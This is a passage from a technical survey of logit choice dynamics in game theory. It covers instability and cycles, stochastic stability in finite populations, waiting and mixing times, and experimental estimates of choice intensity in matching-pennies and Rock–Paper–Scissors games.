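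At β = 5, almost nobody buys the forecast when the price is near its steady level, and each deviation is about 2.6 times as large as the last and has the opposite sign. A deviation of 0.1 becomes −0.26, then 0.68, then −1.22. After the last swing, the forecast is worth far more than it costs, and 99.9 per cent of producers buy it. This brings the next price to within 0.001 of the steady level, so producers soon stop paying for forecasts and the deviations start to grow again. Hommes and Brock showed that at high β this switching leads to irregular price fluctuations.

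### Feedback from the environment

Raising β does not always keep a population in motion. Paarporn (2023), in *The madness of people*, studies people who share a resource, such as a pasture, and choose in continuous time whether to use it with restraint. Let x be the share who cooperate by doing so and r the level of the resource, from 0 to 1. In Paarporn's numerical example, the resource grows only if more than 5/9 of the population cooperates. The payoff advantage of cooperating is

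g = 2x − 0.5 + r(0.25 − 2.25x).

When the resource is plentiful (r = 1), people always earn more by overusing it (defecting). When it has collapsed (r = 0), they earn more by cooperating only if more than a quarter of the population cooperates.

As β rises, the population goes through four regimes:

| β | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| below 0.37 | The resource collapses because choices are too random for enough people to cooperate |
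| 0.37 to 5.68 | The resource settles at a positive level |
| 5.68 to about 7.84 | The resource and cooperation rise and fall in a cycle |
| above about 7.84 | The resource collapses and almost everyone defects |

At the positive equilibrium, cooperation becomes more attractive as more people cooperate. Above β = 5.68 this feedback is strong enough to make the equilibrium unstable, and a cycle appears. From β ≈ 7.18 there is also a collapsed state, with no resource and few people cooperating. At β = 7.75 some starting points lead to the cycle and others to the collapsed state. By β = 8 the cycle has disappeared, and only 2.8 per cent of the population cooperates in the collapsed state. Paarporn proves that the positive equilibrium becomes unstable at 5.68, but the evidence that the cycle disappears comes from simulations. It is conjectured to disappear because it grows until it reaches states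 from which the resource collapses.

At high β the population settles again, but in a much worse state, with the resource collapsed. The positive equilibrium still exists but remains unstable. A small reduction in β does not restore the resource, because the collapsed state is stable until β falls below 7.18. With these payoffs imitation always leads to collapse, so moderately noisy logit choice does better than either imitation or highly precise choice.

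Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin (2026), in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning*, find a similar benefit of noise in an epidemic. People choose whether to keep their distance from others, which prevents them from spreading the disease. When there is no disease, distancing only lowers a person's payoff, so at high β almost nobody does it and a new infection can spread. At low β, many people keep their distance anyway. For example, suppose each infected person would infect 1.5 others if nobody kept their distance, and distancing always lowers a person's payoff by 1 when there is no disease. An outbreak then dies out if at least a third of the population keeps its distance, which happens when β is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In another example, infections and behaviour oscillate indefinitely under imitation but settle at a steady level of infection under logit choice with a low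 enough β.

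## Finite populations and the order of the limits

The deterministic model assumes a population so large that chance in individual choices averages out. In a finite population of N agents, chance eventually moves the population away from even an equilibrium that is stable in the deterministic model. Over a long enough time, the share of time the population spends in each state no longer depends on where it started. If both N and the intensity β are large, it usually spends nearly all of that time near one equilibrium. Which equilibrium this is can depend on how many agents revise at once and, in some models, on whether N or β goes to infinity first.

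### One long-run distribution

Suppose that at each step one of the N agents, drawn at random, revises by the logit rule. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state, so the states form a Markov chain. At any finite β a reviser may choose any strategy, including the current one, so the chain can get from any state to any other within N revisions and can also stay where it is. By a standard theorem, it therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities over the states that does not change after a further revision. From any initial state, the probability that the population is in a given state tends to that state's stationary probability, and so does the share of time the population spends there. Ferraioli, in *Logit Dynamics*, calls this distribution a logit equilibrium, although elsewhere the term means a fixed point of the logit choice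 function.

The deterministic model can have several stable points, whereas the finite-population chain has a single stationary distribution. In the standards game (π₁ = x₁ and π₂ = 2x₂) at β = 4, the share of a deterministic population using standard 1 settles near 97.6 or 0.03 per cent, depending on where it starts. Sandholm computes the stationary distribution for 100 agents at the same β in a Stag Hunt with the same payoff difference, where hunting stag corresponds to using standard 1. Virtually all the probability falls on states in which at most one agent hunts stag.

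### How long the deterministic path is a good guide

Let one unit of time be N revisions, so that each agent revises once on average. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, bound the probability that any share strays by ε or more from the path of the differential equation before time T. For large enough N it is at most

2m exp(−cε²N),

where m is the number of shares that can vary independently. The constant c does not depend on N, but it shrinks at least exponentially as T grows. For any fixed time span, then, a large enough population almost certainly follows the deterministic path.

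If each agent instead revises with probability α in each period, the expected next state is the discrete update from the first section. Each strategy's share has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√N) around its expected value, so over a fixed number of periods a large population follows the discrete path, including any cycles.

Near a stable equilibrium, random choices push the shares away from it and the logit response pulls them back. When there are two strategies and agents revise one at a time, the long-run variance of x₁ is approximately x₁(1−x₁)/(N(1−λ)), where λ is the slope of the logit response. For the two equally good roads at β = 4, this gives a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points with 100 drivers and 0.29 with 10,000.

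A finite population stays near an unstable equilibrium only briefly. At β = 3, for example, a population that starts evenly split between two equally good standards moves clearly to one side after roughly ln N revisions per agent, or about 9 when N = 10,000.

### Zero intensity

At β = 0, once every agent has revised, their choices are independent and uniform, so all nᴺ assignments of n strategies to N agents are equally likely. With two strategies, the share of strategy 1 among 100 agents lies between 40 and 60 per cent with probability 0.96, but three agents all use the same strategy with probability 0.25. A finite population is at the uniform state only on average, and its shares are reliably close to uniform only when N is large. The order of the limits makes no difference here, because if N grows first, the shares concentrate at the only logit equilibrium, which then moves to the uniform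 state as β goes to 0.

### High intensity in potential games

For a finite number of players, a potential is a function Φ of everyone's strategies that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. With one reviser at a time, the long-run probability of a list of strategies s is then proportional to

exp(βΦ(s)).

Blume's work on players on a lattice led to this result. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) states it for all potential games.

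If two lists s and s′ differ only in one agent's strategy, the logit probabilities of moving from s to s′ and back have the same denominator, because the other agents' strategies are the same. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore exp(β(Φ(s′) − Φ(s))). If s and s′ have probabilities proportional to exp(βΦ), the chain moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s, so the distribution does not change. As β goes to infinity, all the probability goes to the lists with the highest potential. Lists that keep positive probability in this limit are called stochastically stable.

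When three agents play the standards game, the payoff from using standard 1 is the share of the other two agents who use it, and the payoff from using standard 2 is twice the share who use that. Each pair of agents on standard 1 then adds 1/2 to the potential, and each pair on standard 2 adds 1.

| Agents using standard 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability at β = 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
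| Probability at β = 1 | 0.533 | 0.216 | 0.131 | 0.119 |
| Probability at β = 2 | 0.889 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| Probability at β = 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

It is a strict equilibrium for everyone to use standard 1, and also for everyone to use standard 2. But the first state is e^(−1.5β) times as likely as the second, so only the second is stochastically stable.

In a large population, many different lists of strategies produce the same shares x. Their number grows approximately like exp(N·H(x)), where H is entropy. If Φ now stands for the potential per agent, the long-run probability of the shares x is roughly proportional to

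exp(N(βΦ(x) + H(x))).

Dividing the expression inside the outer brackets by β gives Φ + H/β, which increases along every path of the continuous-time logit dynamic in a potential game. Its local maxima are the stable logit equilibria. The deterministic population converges to a local maximum determined by its starting point, while a large finite population eventually spends nearly all its time at the highest one.

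The earlier example of a new product competing with 19 old ones shows the difference. A deterministic population stays near the old products until β rises to 12.63, but in the long-run distribution for large N, the new product's typical share jumps from 5.5 to 94.5 per cent at β ≈ 6.40.

The equilibrium at the end of the principal branch need not have the highest potential. Sandholm analyses a Stag Hunt in which hunting hare yields 2 and hunting stag yields 7x², where x is the share of stag hunters. At an even split, stag yields only 1.75, so the principal branch leads to hare. The all-hare equilibrium also attracts more than half of all starting points in the deterministic model. Yet the potential per agent is higher by 1/3 when everyone hunts stag, and at β = 4 a population of 100 spends almost all its time there. Switching to hare when all others hunt stag lowers an agent's payoff by 5,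 while the opposite mistake lowers it by 2, so logit agents abandon stag less readily. If mistakes were equally likely regardless of the payoff lost, the population would spend nearly all its time near hare.

### Waiting times

A population may take an extremely long time to reach its long-run distribution. Under the logit rule at high β, a mistake that lowers an agent's payoff by d has a probability of about e^(−βd). *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2017) explains that the probability of escaping an equilibrium therefore depends on the sum of the payoff losses along the escape path. The most likely path has the smallest total loss, and the expected time to escape grows exponentially with β times that loss.

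When all three agents in the example use standard 1, a single mistake with a payoff loss of 1 is enough to start the move to standard 2, because either of the other two agents then gains by switching. The expected wait until all three use standard 2 is 247 revisions at β = 5 and about 33,000 at β = 10. The return to standard 1 requires two mistakes, with payoff losses of 2 and 1/2, and takes about 437,000 revisions on average even at β = 5.

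With N agents, about a third of them must leave standard 1 by mistake before standard 2 becomes the better choice. Their losses add up to about N/6, so for a given N the wait for this to happen grows like exp(βN/6) as β increases. At a fixed β, the wait grows more slowly with N than in this formula, because there are many ways to choose which agents make the mistakes. It grows like exp(0.084N) at β = 4 and like exp(1.04N) at β = 10. For 100 agents, the wait is tens of thousands of revisions per agent at β = 4 and more than 10⁴⁵ at β = 10. Even at one revision per agent per second, the second wait would far exceed the age of the universe, so in practice such a population stays with standard 1, as the deterministic model predicts. Benaïm and Weibull prove more generally that the time to leave the neighbourhood of an attractor of the differential equation grows exponentially with N.

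Auletta and colleagues study the mixing time, which is the number of revisions needed for the distribution of states to get close to the stationary distribution from any starting state. For potential games, their upper bound is a polynomial in N times an exponential in β and the game's potential differences. Some coordination games do take exponentially long to mix. At very low β, the mixing time is always polynomial in N.

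Mixing time also depends on the network of interactions. Suppose that agents on a ring earn 1 for each of their two neighbours who uses the same standard. If all agents start on one standard, the first to switch loses 2. After that, an agent next to one who has switched has one neighbour on each standard and can switch at no loss, so the total loss is 2 however long the ring is. If every agent interacts with every other, the loss grows with N. Auletta and colleagues accordingly find much shorter mixing times on a ring than in a fully connected population.

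If every player has a dominant strategy, the mixing time has a bound that does not depend on β. A dominant strategy earns at least as much as any other, so a revising player with m strategies picks it with probability at least 1/m at every β. The players therefore never get stuck at other strategy profiles, even at very high intensity. However, the bound is of order mᴺ, and Auletta and colleagues show that exponential growth in N is unavoidable in general.

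When mixing is slow, Ferraioli suggests describing the intermediate period with metastable distributions. If the starting state is drawn from such a distribution, the distribution of later states stays close to it for a long but limited time.

### When several agents revise at once

The exponential formula assumes one reviser at a time. Suppose there are two drivers and two roads, and a driver earns 1 alone on a road and 0 when sharing it. With one reviser at a time, the drivers use different roads with long-run probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which is 0.993 at β = 5. But if both revise in every period, they share a road half the time in the long run, whatever β is. At high β, drivers who share a road will probably both switch and end up sharing the other one. They rarely leave this pattern, but drivers on different roads are just as unlikely to start sharing. The same overshooting makes multipliers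 large and negative under full revision in the deterministic model.

In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) characterise the stochastically stable states for arbitrary rules about who may revise together. As above, the calculation compares total payoff losses, but when several agents revise together, each one's loss is calculated against the strategies the others used before the revision. They show that if agents can revise together, the states of highest potential need not be the stochastically stable ones, even in potential games.

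Occasional solo revisions rule out some of these outcomes. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, consider games in which best responses by one player at a time can lead from every state to a strict equilibrium. If each player has some chance of being the only reviser, all stochastically stable states in such a game are strict equilibria. The two-driver game meets these conditions if each driver revises independently with probability 1/2. When the drivers share a road, one of them soon gets to switch alone, and at high β they almost always use different roads.

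The condition on strict equilibria is necessary. Suppose two players each earn 1 unless both choose B, in which case both earn 0. If only one player revises at a time, the probability that both choose B goes to zero as β grows. But when both choose A, each is indifferent between A and B, so if they can revise together, they may both switch to B. If they revise together in every period, they both choose B one ninth of the time in the high-intensity limit, although this is not a Nash equilibrium. Because of this example, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer corrected a theorem in their 2010 paper that had claimed convergence to Nash equilibria for a class of games that includes this one.

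In some other games, the timing of revisions does not matter. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove in *Robust stochastic stability* that the states of highest potential survive under every revision rule in symmetric supermodular games with two strategies. The standards game is one of these, so standard 2 survives however many agents revise at once.

When all players revise in every period, the chain still has a single stationary distribution, but it is no longer proportional to exp(βΦ) in general. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (2012) shows that this chain is still reversible exactly when each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from two-player potential games with neighbours on a network. Reversible means that the chain moves between any two states equally often in both directions. As when one player revises at a time, the mixing time is exponential in β for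 some of these games and bounded for others.

Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* compares parallel and sequential revision under a different rule. Each agent meets one random partner per period, and revisers adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff, except that they make mistakes with a fixed probability ε, regardless of how much payoff they lose. The game is a coordination game, such as the Stag Hunt, in which one equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff and the other is risk-dominant.

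Under parallel revision, the better-paying equilibrium prevails. Suppose everyone hunts hare and two agents switch to stag by mistake. If they meet, stag has the higher average payoff in that period, and the whole population adopts it. The reverse change requires mistakes by a fixed fraction of the population. Miękisz's theorem is stated for every population size, but another theorem in the same paper shows that it fails for small populations. With payoffs of 4 for a joint stag hunt, 0 for a lone stag hunter and 3 for hare, a single hare hunter among four agents earns 3 while the stag hunters average 8/3, so one mistake is enough to switch the whole population from stag to hare.

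Under sequential revision, a lucky meeting can change only one agent's choice before everyone is matched again. For small fixed ε and large N, nearly everyone then hunts hare, the risk-dominant choice.

### Which limit comes first

The starting point can determine the outcome over a fixed time span but not in the long run, so it matters whether N or time goes to infinity first. The order of the limits in N and β matters less under logit choice. By the large-N formula, the logarithm of the long-run probability of x, divided by βN, is approximately Φ(x) + H(x)/β minus the maximum of this function. Entropy is bounded, so H(x)/β vanishes as β grows, leaving Φ(x) minus its maximum. Letting β go to infinity first gives the same expression, because the potential per agent converges to Φ as N grows. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic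 stability*, proves this agreement for two-strategy games with one population. The proof covers a broad class of noisy best-response rules, including the logit, and also allows both limits to be taken at once.

Imitation with rare mutations behaves differently. In an example that Sandholm takes from Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, the only Nash equilibrium is mixed, with 2/3 of agents using strategy 1. With 100 agents and a mutation rate of 0.1, strategy 1's share is around 64 per cent most of the time. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, everyone uses strategy 1 for 83 per cent of the time, because agents who only copy others cannot leave that state without a mutation. Taking N to infinity first selects the mixed equilibrium, and taking the mutation rate to zero first selects universal use of strategy 1. Under the logit rule, the population does not get stuck in this way, because a reviser at high β will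 probably adopt an unused strategy if it has a higher payoff. Sandholm considers the large-population limit more relevant in economics, where mutations may not be especially rare.

Random matching can also make the order of the limits matter. In Miękisz's sequential model, taking ε to zero in a large but fixed population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Taking N to infinity at a small fixed ε selects the risk-dominant one, because average payoffs in a large population hardly depend on who meets whom.

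With two populations, the result of taking β to infinity can depend on the number of agents. *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2011) takes the noise to zero first and then lets the populations grow. Suppose that outcome 1 gives a payoff of 10 to an agent in role 1 and 2 to an agent in role 2, that outcome 2 gives 3 to each, and that failing to coordinate gives 0. With one agent in each role, the smallest payoff loss from a mistake is 2 at outcome 1 and 3 at outcome 2. Outcome 2 is therefore selected as the noise goes to zero, even though outcome 1 is risk-dominant because 10 × 2 exceeds 3 × 3.

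With two agents in each role, outcome 1 survives instead. Both agents in role 2 must abandon it by mistake, at a total cost of 4, before those in role 1 want to follow, while a single mistake costing 3 is still enough to end outcome 2. With a large number N of agents in each role, leaving outcome 1 costs about 20N/13 and leaving outcome 2 about 9N/13. The numerators, 20 and 9, are the products that define risk dominance, so under logit choice the risk-dominant outcome survives in large populations even when the stakes are unequal. In the earlier example with payoffs of 32 and 1 against 8 and 9, the risk-dominant outcome is outcome 2, whereas the principal branch leads to outcome 1. Staudigl described the effect of the order of limits in general games as an open question.

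## How large the intensity is in experiments

In laboratory games, fitted intensities mostly lie between the two limits, with people favoring options with higher payoffs but not always choosing them. Some estimates are low enough for the equilibrium to be stable even if everyone revises at once, while others are several times too high for that. A β fitted to one game is hard to apply to another because it depends on payoff units, differences between people and the assumed shape of their errors.

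### Estimates from matching games

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit model to several earlier experiments by maximum likelihood. For each experiment, they chose the logit equilibrium that makes the observed choices most probable. They converted all payoffs into 1982 US cents, so their β is in units of 1/cent.

One of the experiments, by Jack Ochs, is an uneven version of matching pennies. The row player earns 1.11 cents if the outcome is Up and Left, and 0.28 cents if it is Down and Right. In the other two cases the column player earns 1.11 cents. In the Nash equilibrium, Left has probability 1/5, and Up has probability 1/2 despite its larger prize, because the row player's mixture has to keep the column player indifferent. In a logit equilibrium with positive β, however, row players choose Up more than half the time.

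In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) reproduced the estimates and added a second method, which takes the other side's observed choices as given and fits a logit response to the resulting payoffs.

| Periods | Share of Up | Share of Left | β, equilibrium method | β, observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
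| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | infinite | 0 |

In the last four periods, the first method estimates the intensity at its high limit and the second at its low limit. Row players chose Up less than half the time, which doesn't happen in any logit equilibrium of this game, so the first method's best fit is the Nash end of the branch. But given the other side's choices, Up earned row players more than Down (0.32 cents against 0.20), and Left earned column players more than Right (0.61 against 0.51). Both sides chose the worse option more often, so the second method estimates no response to payoffs. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, warn that the two methods can differ this much in games with mixed equilibria.

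Small samples add uncertainty. Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays each, with a true β of 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2.

McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for two zero-sum games with larger stakes include about 1.3 for Barry O'Neill's game, which has four strategies per player, and about 0.25 for Rapoport and Boebel's, which has five. The eigenvalues λ of the logit response have no units, which makes them useful for comparing the games. They are imaginary in all three games, so the equilibrium is stable if α < 2/(1 + |λ|²) for the largest |λ|.

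| Experiment | Fitted β | Largest modulus of λ | Stable revision shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, periods 1–16 | 1.85 | 0.77 | any |
| Ochs, periods 33–48 | 3.31 | 1.30 | below 0.74 |
| O'Neill | 1.3 | 4.7 | below 0.087 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 0.25 | 0.9 | any |

O'Neill's players had a lower β than Ochs's in the first 16 periods, but their stakes were about eight times as high, so their fitted response is much stronger. If O'Neill's players had all revised by the logit rule in every period, their choices would have cycled.

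### Cycles in Rock–Paper–Scissors

Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, tested for cycles directly. They divided 72 students into twelve groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer randomly paired the members of each group. A win paid 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0, and each point was worth 0.15 yuan. After each round, players saw only their opponent's choice and their own payoff.

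The researchers counted how many times each group's shares circled the uniform state, subtracting turns in the opposite direction. The average was 8.5 net turns in 300 rounds, or 0.029 ± 0.009 per round. Nine of the twelve groups turned in the direction that best responses predict, from Rock to Paper to Scissors. A logit model in which all six players revise every round reproduces the average frequency at β = 0.20.

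These payoffs are the zero-sum payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 plus a constant, so β can be compared directly with the full-revision threshold of 1.73. The fitted β is 12 per cent of that threshold. Per yuan, the fitted value is 1.3 and the threshold is 11.5. In an infinite population with this β, a displacement from the uniform state would shrink to 12 per cent of its size in one round, and the cycle would disappear almost at once.

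The groups kept cycling because they were small. Chance repeatedly pushes the shares away from uniform, and the logit response to each displacement points a quarter-turn ahead. If the random part of each new state is roughly normal and equally spread in all directions, the average turn at low β is (π/2)(β/√3) radians per round. Dividing by 2π gives a frequency of

β/(4√3),

which is 0.029 at β = 0.20. The same formula turns the 95 per cent confidence interval for the frequency, 0.009 to 0.048, into a range for β of about 0.06 to 0.33. All of it is far below the threshold.

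Xu and colleagues caution that their model is only phenomenological, because it assumes that players respond to the share of the whole group choosing each action, which they could not see. This assumption matters little at such a low β. If each player instead makes a logit response to the last opponent's choice, as in Osawa's model with a sample of one, the rotation is weaker by less than 1 per cent. The model also matches how often the groups visited each state, but random play would match this almost equally well. The model does not explain why players chose Rock 35.7 per cent of the time, more than four standard errors above one third.

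Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins studied a version in which each subject plays against the choices of all the others, and asked whether cycles fade when subjects must choose simultaneously. Xu and colleagues later found no fading over 300 rounds.

Few experiments reveal the revision share, but Dindo and Tuinstra (2010), in *A class of evolutionary models for participation games with negative feedback*, report one that hints at it. In six groups of seven, subjects decided 50 times whether to join a project that paid more than staying out only if at most four joined. On average 57.0 per cent joined, close to the 57.9 per cent of the symmetric mixed equilibrium, and participation fluctuated until the end. Subjects switched only 14 times on average, while independent draws from the equilibrium mixture would give 23.9 switches. If revisers drew from that mixture and everyone else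 repeated their last choice, the ratio of 14 to 23.9 would imply α ≈ 0.6. But some subjects almost always joined and others almost never did, so fixed habits may explain part of the difference.

### Units and differences between people

If β, measured in units of 1/cent, is a stable trait, higher stakes should bring choices closer to best responses. Haile and colleagues cite several studies in which β was not stable. For example, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found that one fixed noise distribution predicted poorly across games, and suggested that the noise varies with the scale of payoffs. If noise rose in exact proportion to payoffs, multiplying the stakes by ten would not bring choices any closer to best responses.

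Differences between people also distort the estimates. Suppose that half of a population has β = 1 and half has β = 9. When one option pays 0.1 more than the other, 61.8 per cent choose the better option, as if everyone had β = 4.8. When it pays 1 more, 86.5 per cent choose it, as if everyone had β = 1.9. At this larger difference, people with β = 9 almost always choose the better option, so nearly all the mistakes come from people with β = 1.

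Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, explains that a mixture of different logit responders is not a logit responder, and that fitting a single β makes people look less rational than they are on average. The companion paper *Homogeneity Bias* adds that we should not expect the fitted values to agree across games. The bias matters for stability because payoff gaps are small near an even split between two equally good options, so the population's response there depends on the average β, which is 5 in the example. A researcher who estimated 1.9 from a game with large payoff gaps would think the population much more stable than it is.

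### Can the model fail?

A more basic objection is that a good fit in a single game is no evidence for quantal response equilibrium, because Haile and colleagues proved that random payoff shocks can reproduce any behaviour. In an example of their construction with two strategies, strategy 2 earns 1 more than strategy 1, and its shock is uniform between −5.5 and 5.5. Strategy 1 receives the same shock plus 1.1, except that 11 is subtracted whenever the sum exceeds 5.5. Both shocks then have the same uniform distribution with mean zero. Yet strategy 1 has the higher total payoff unless the subtraction occurs, so agents choose the worse strategy 90 per cent of the time. Changing the width of the range can produce any other frequency.

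The logit form removes this freedom. As Haile and colleagues acknowledge, the possible equilibria then lie on curves, and observed behaviour need not lie on them. How much the logit form rules out depends on the game. In one of McKelvey and Palfrey's games with three strategies per player, logit equilibria above a certain β give one strategy almost no weight and allow nearly any split between the other two in which the Nash strategy is at least as common. A good fit in that game is therefore weak evidence for the logit model.

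In reply to the objection, Goeree and colleagues proposed regular quantal response equilibrium, in which better options are always more likely to be chosen. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) had already reported an experiment that can refute such a model. Each player chose between a safe option that paid 160 or 200 and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. If players care only about expected money, column players choose the risky option at least half the time in every such equilibrium. In the experiment they chose it 35 per cent of the time, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions.

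The researchers concluded that the players were risk averse. Estimates of the risk-aversion parameter were similar in three separate sets of experiments (0.42, 0.44 and 0.43), which suggests that the parameter is not merely an ad hoc fix for the model. Risk aversion also helps to explain why the plain logit model overestimates the effect of the large prize in Ochs's games. In periods 1–16, for instance, the fitted share of Up is 0.616, but the observed share is 0.527.

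Another way to test the model is to vary payoffs across games while assuming that the error distribution stays the same. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) did this with a series of matching-pennies games in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They estimated a separate utility function and error distribution for each participant, without fixing the shape of either. The test then rejected quantal response for 30 per cent of participants, compared with 70 per cent under the usual restrictions.

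The data strongly rejected the logit form itself. The estimated errors were more often small or extremely large, and less often moderate, than a logistic distribution implies. Participants also tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen. The excess of extremely large errors means that mistakes with large payoff losses do not become rare as quickly as the logit rule implies. This is a particular problem for the high-intensity limit, because the exponentially small error rates near strict equilibria and the enormous waiting times in finite populations both depend on the logistic tail. However, the experiment used games with mixed equilibria, so it did not measure how often people abandon a strict equilibrium.

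### Does the intensity grow with experience?

McKelvey and Palfrey expected players to estimate payoffs more precisely as they gained experience, which would make β rise over time. Ochs's data are consistent with a rise from the second block to the third, but β fell before that, and the infinite value in the last block is not evidence of precise choice. The evidence for a rise is clearer in the Rock–Paper–Scissors groups, which averaged 1.1 net turns in the first 100 rounds, 3.1 in the next 100 and 4.3 in the last 100. These correspond to β of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.30 by the frequency formula. The first value is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and even the last is about a sixth of the stability threshold.

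*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* argues that β may stop rising at a finite value however long people play, because players can improve their payoff estimates only while others' behaviour is steady. The model starts at β = 0 and raises β in small steps, letting play settle under full revision after each step. Learning stops when play no longer converges to a stable equilibrium. The barrier is the last β at which play did converge, and it is specific to the game. Multiplying all payoffs by ten divides the barrier by ten but leaves predicted behaviour unchanged.

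In games without a pure equilibrium, the barrier is generally finite because regular mixed equilibria lose stability under full revision. In Ochs's game, the barrier is about 2.5. At that intensity, Up has probability 0.62 and Left has probability 0.34. Experienced players would stay at these probabilities instead of approaching the Nash probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the barrier is 1.73, but it does not change average play because playing each action with equal probability is the Nash equilibrium.

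A barrier can also block the way to a strict equilibrium. In one example, strategies 1 to 3 form a Rock–Paper–Scissors game in which a win earns 2 and a tie or loss earns 0. Strategy 4 earns the same as strategy 1 against each of these three. Against strategy 4, strategy 4 itself earns 1, strategy 1 earns 0.7, and the other two earn 0. Everyone playing strategy 4 is a strict equilibrium, and the logit equilibrium near it is stable for β above 7.24. But if learners start at β = 0 and become more precise, the equilibrium they follow becomes unstable at β = 2.62, when strategy 4 has a share of only 34 per cent. To reach the strict equilibrium, they would have to keep becoming more precise while play cycled.

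The argument explains why noise might persist in some games, but it cannot explain all the noise in the experiments. The intensity of the Rock–Paper–Scissors players was far below their barrier, but the estimate of 3.31 for Ochs's third block is above the barrier of 2.5. Partial revision could account for the higher estimate, since the barrier rises to about 4.5 if half the players revise at a time. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would allow higher precision.

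If players weight all past periods equally, as in stochastic fictitious play, the fixed limit on β can disappear in zero-sum games. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the threshold in period t becomes β = √(6t − 3), which is about 24 by period 100 and keeps growing. β can therefore rise without bound as long as it rises more slowly than the threshold.
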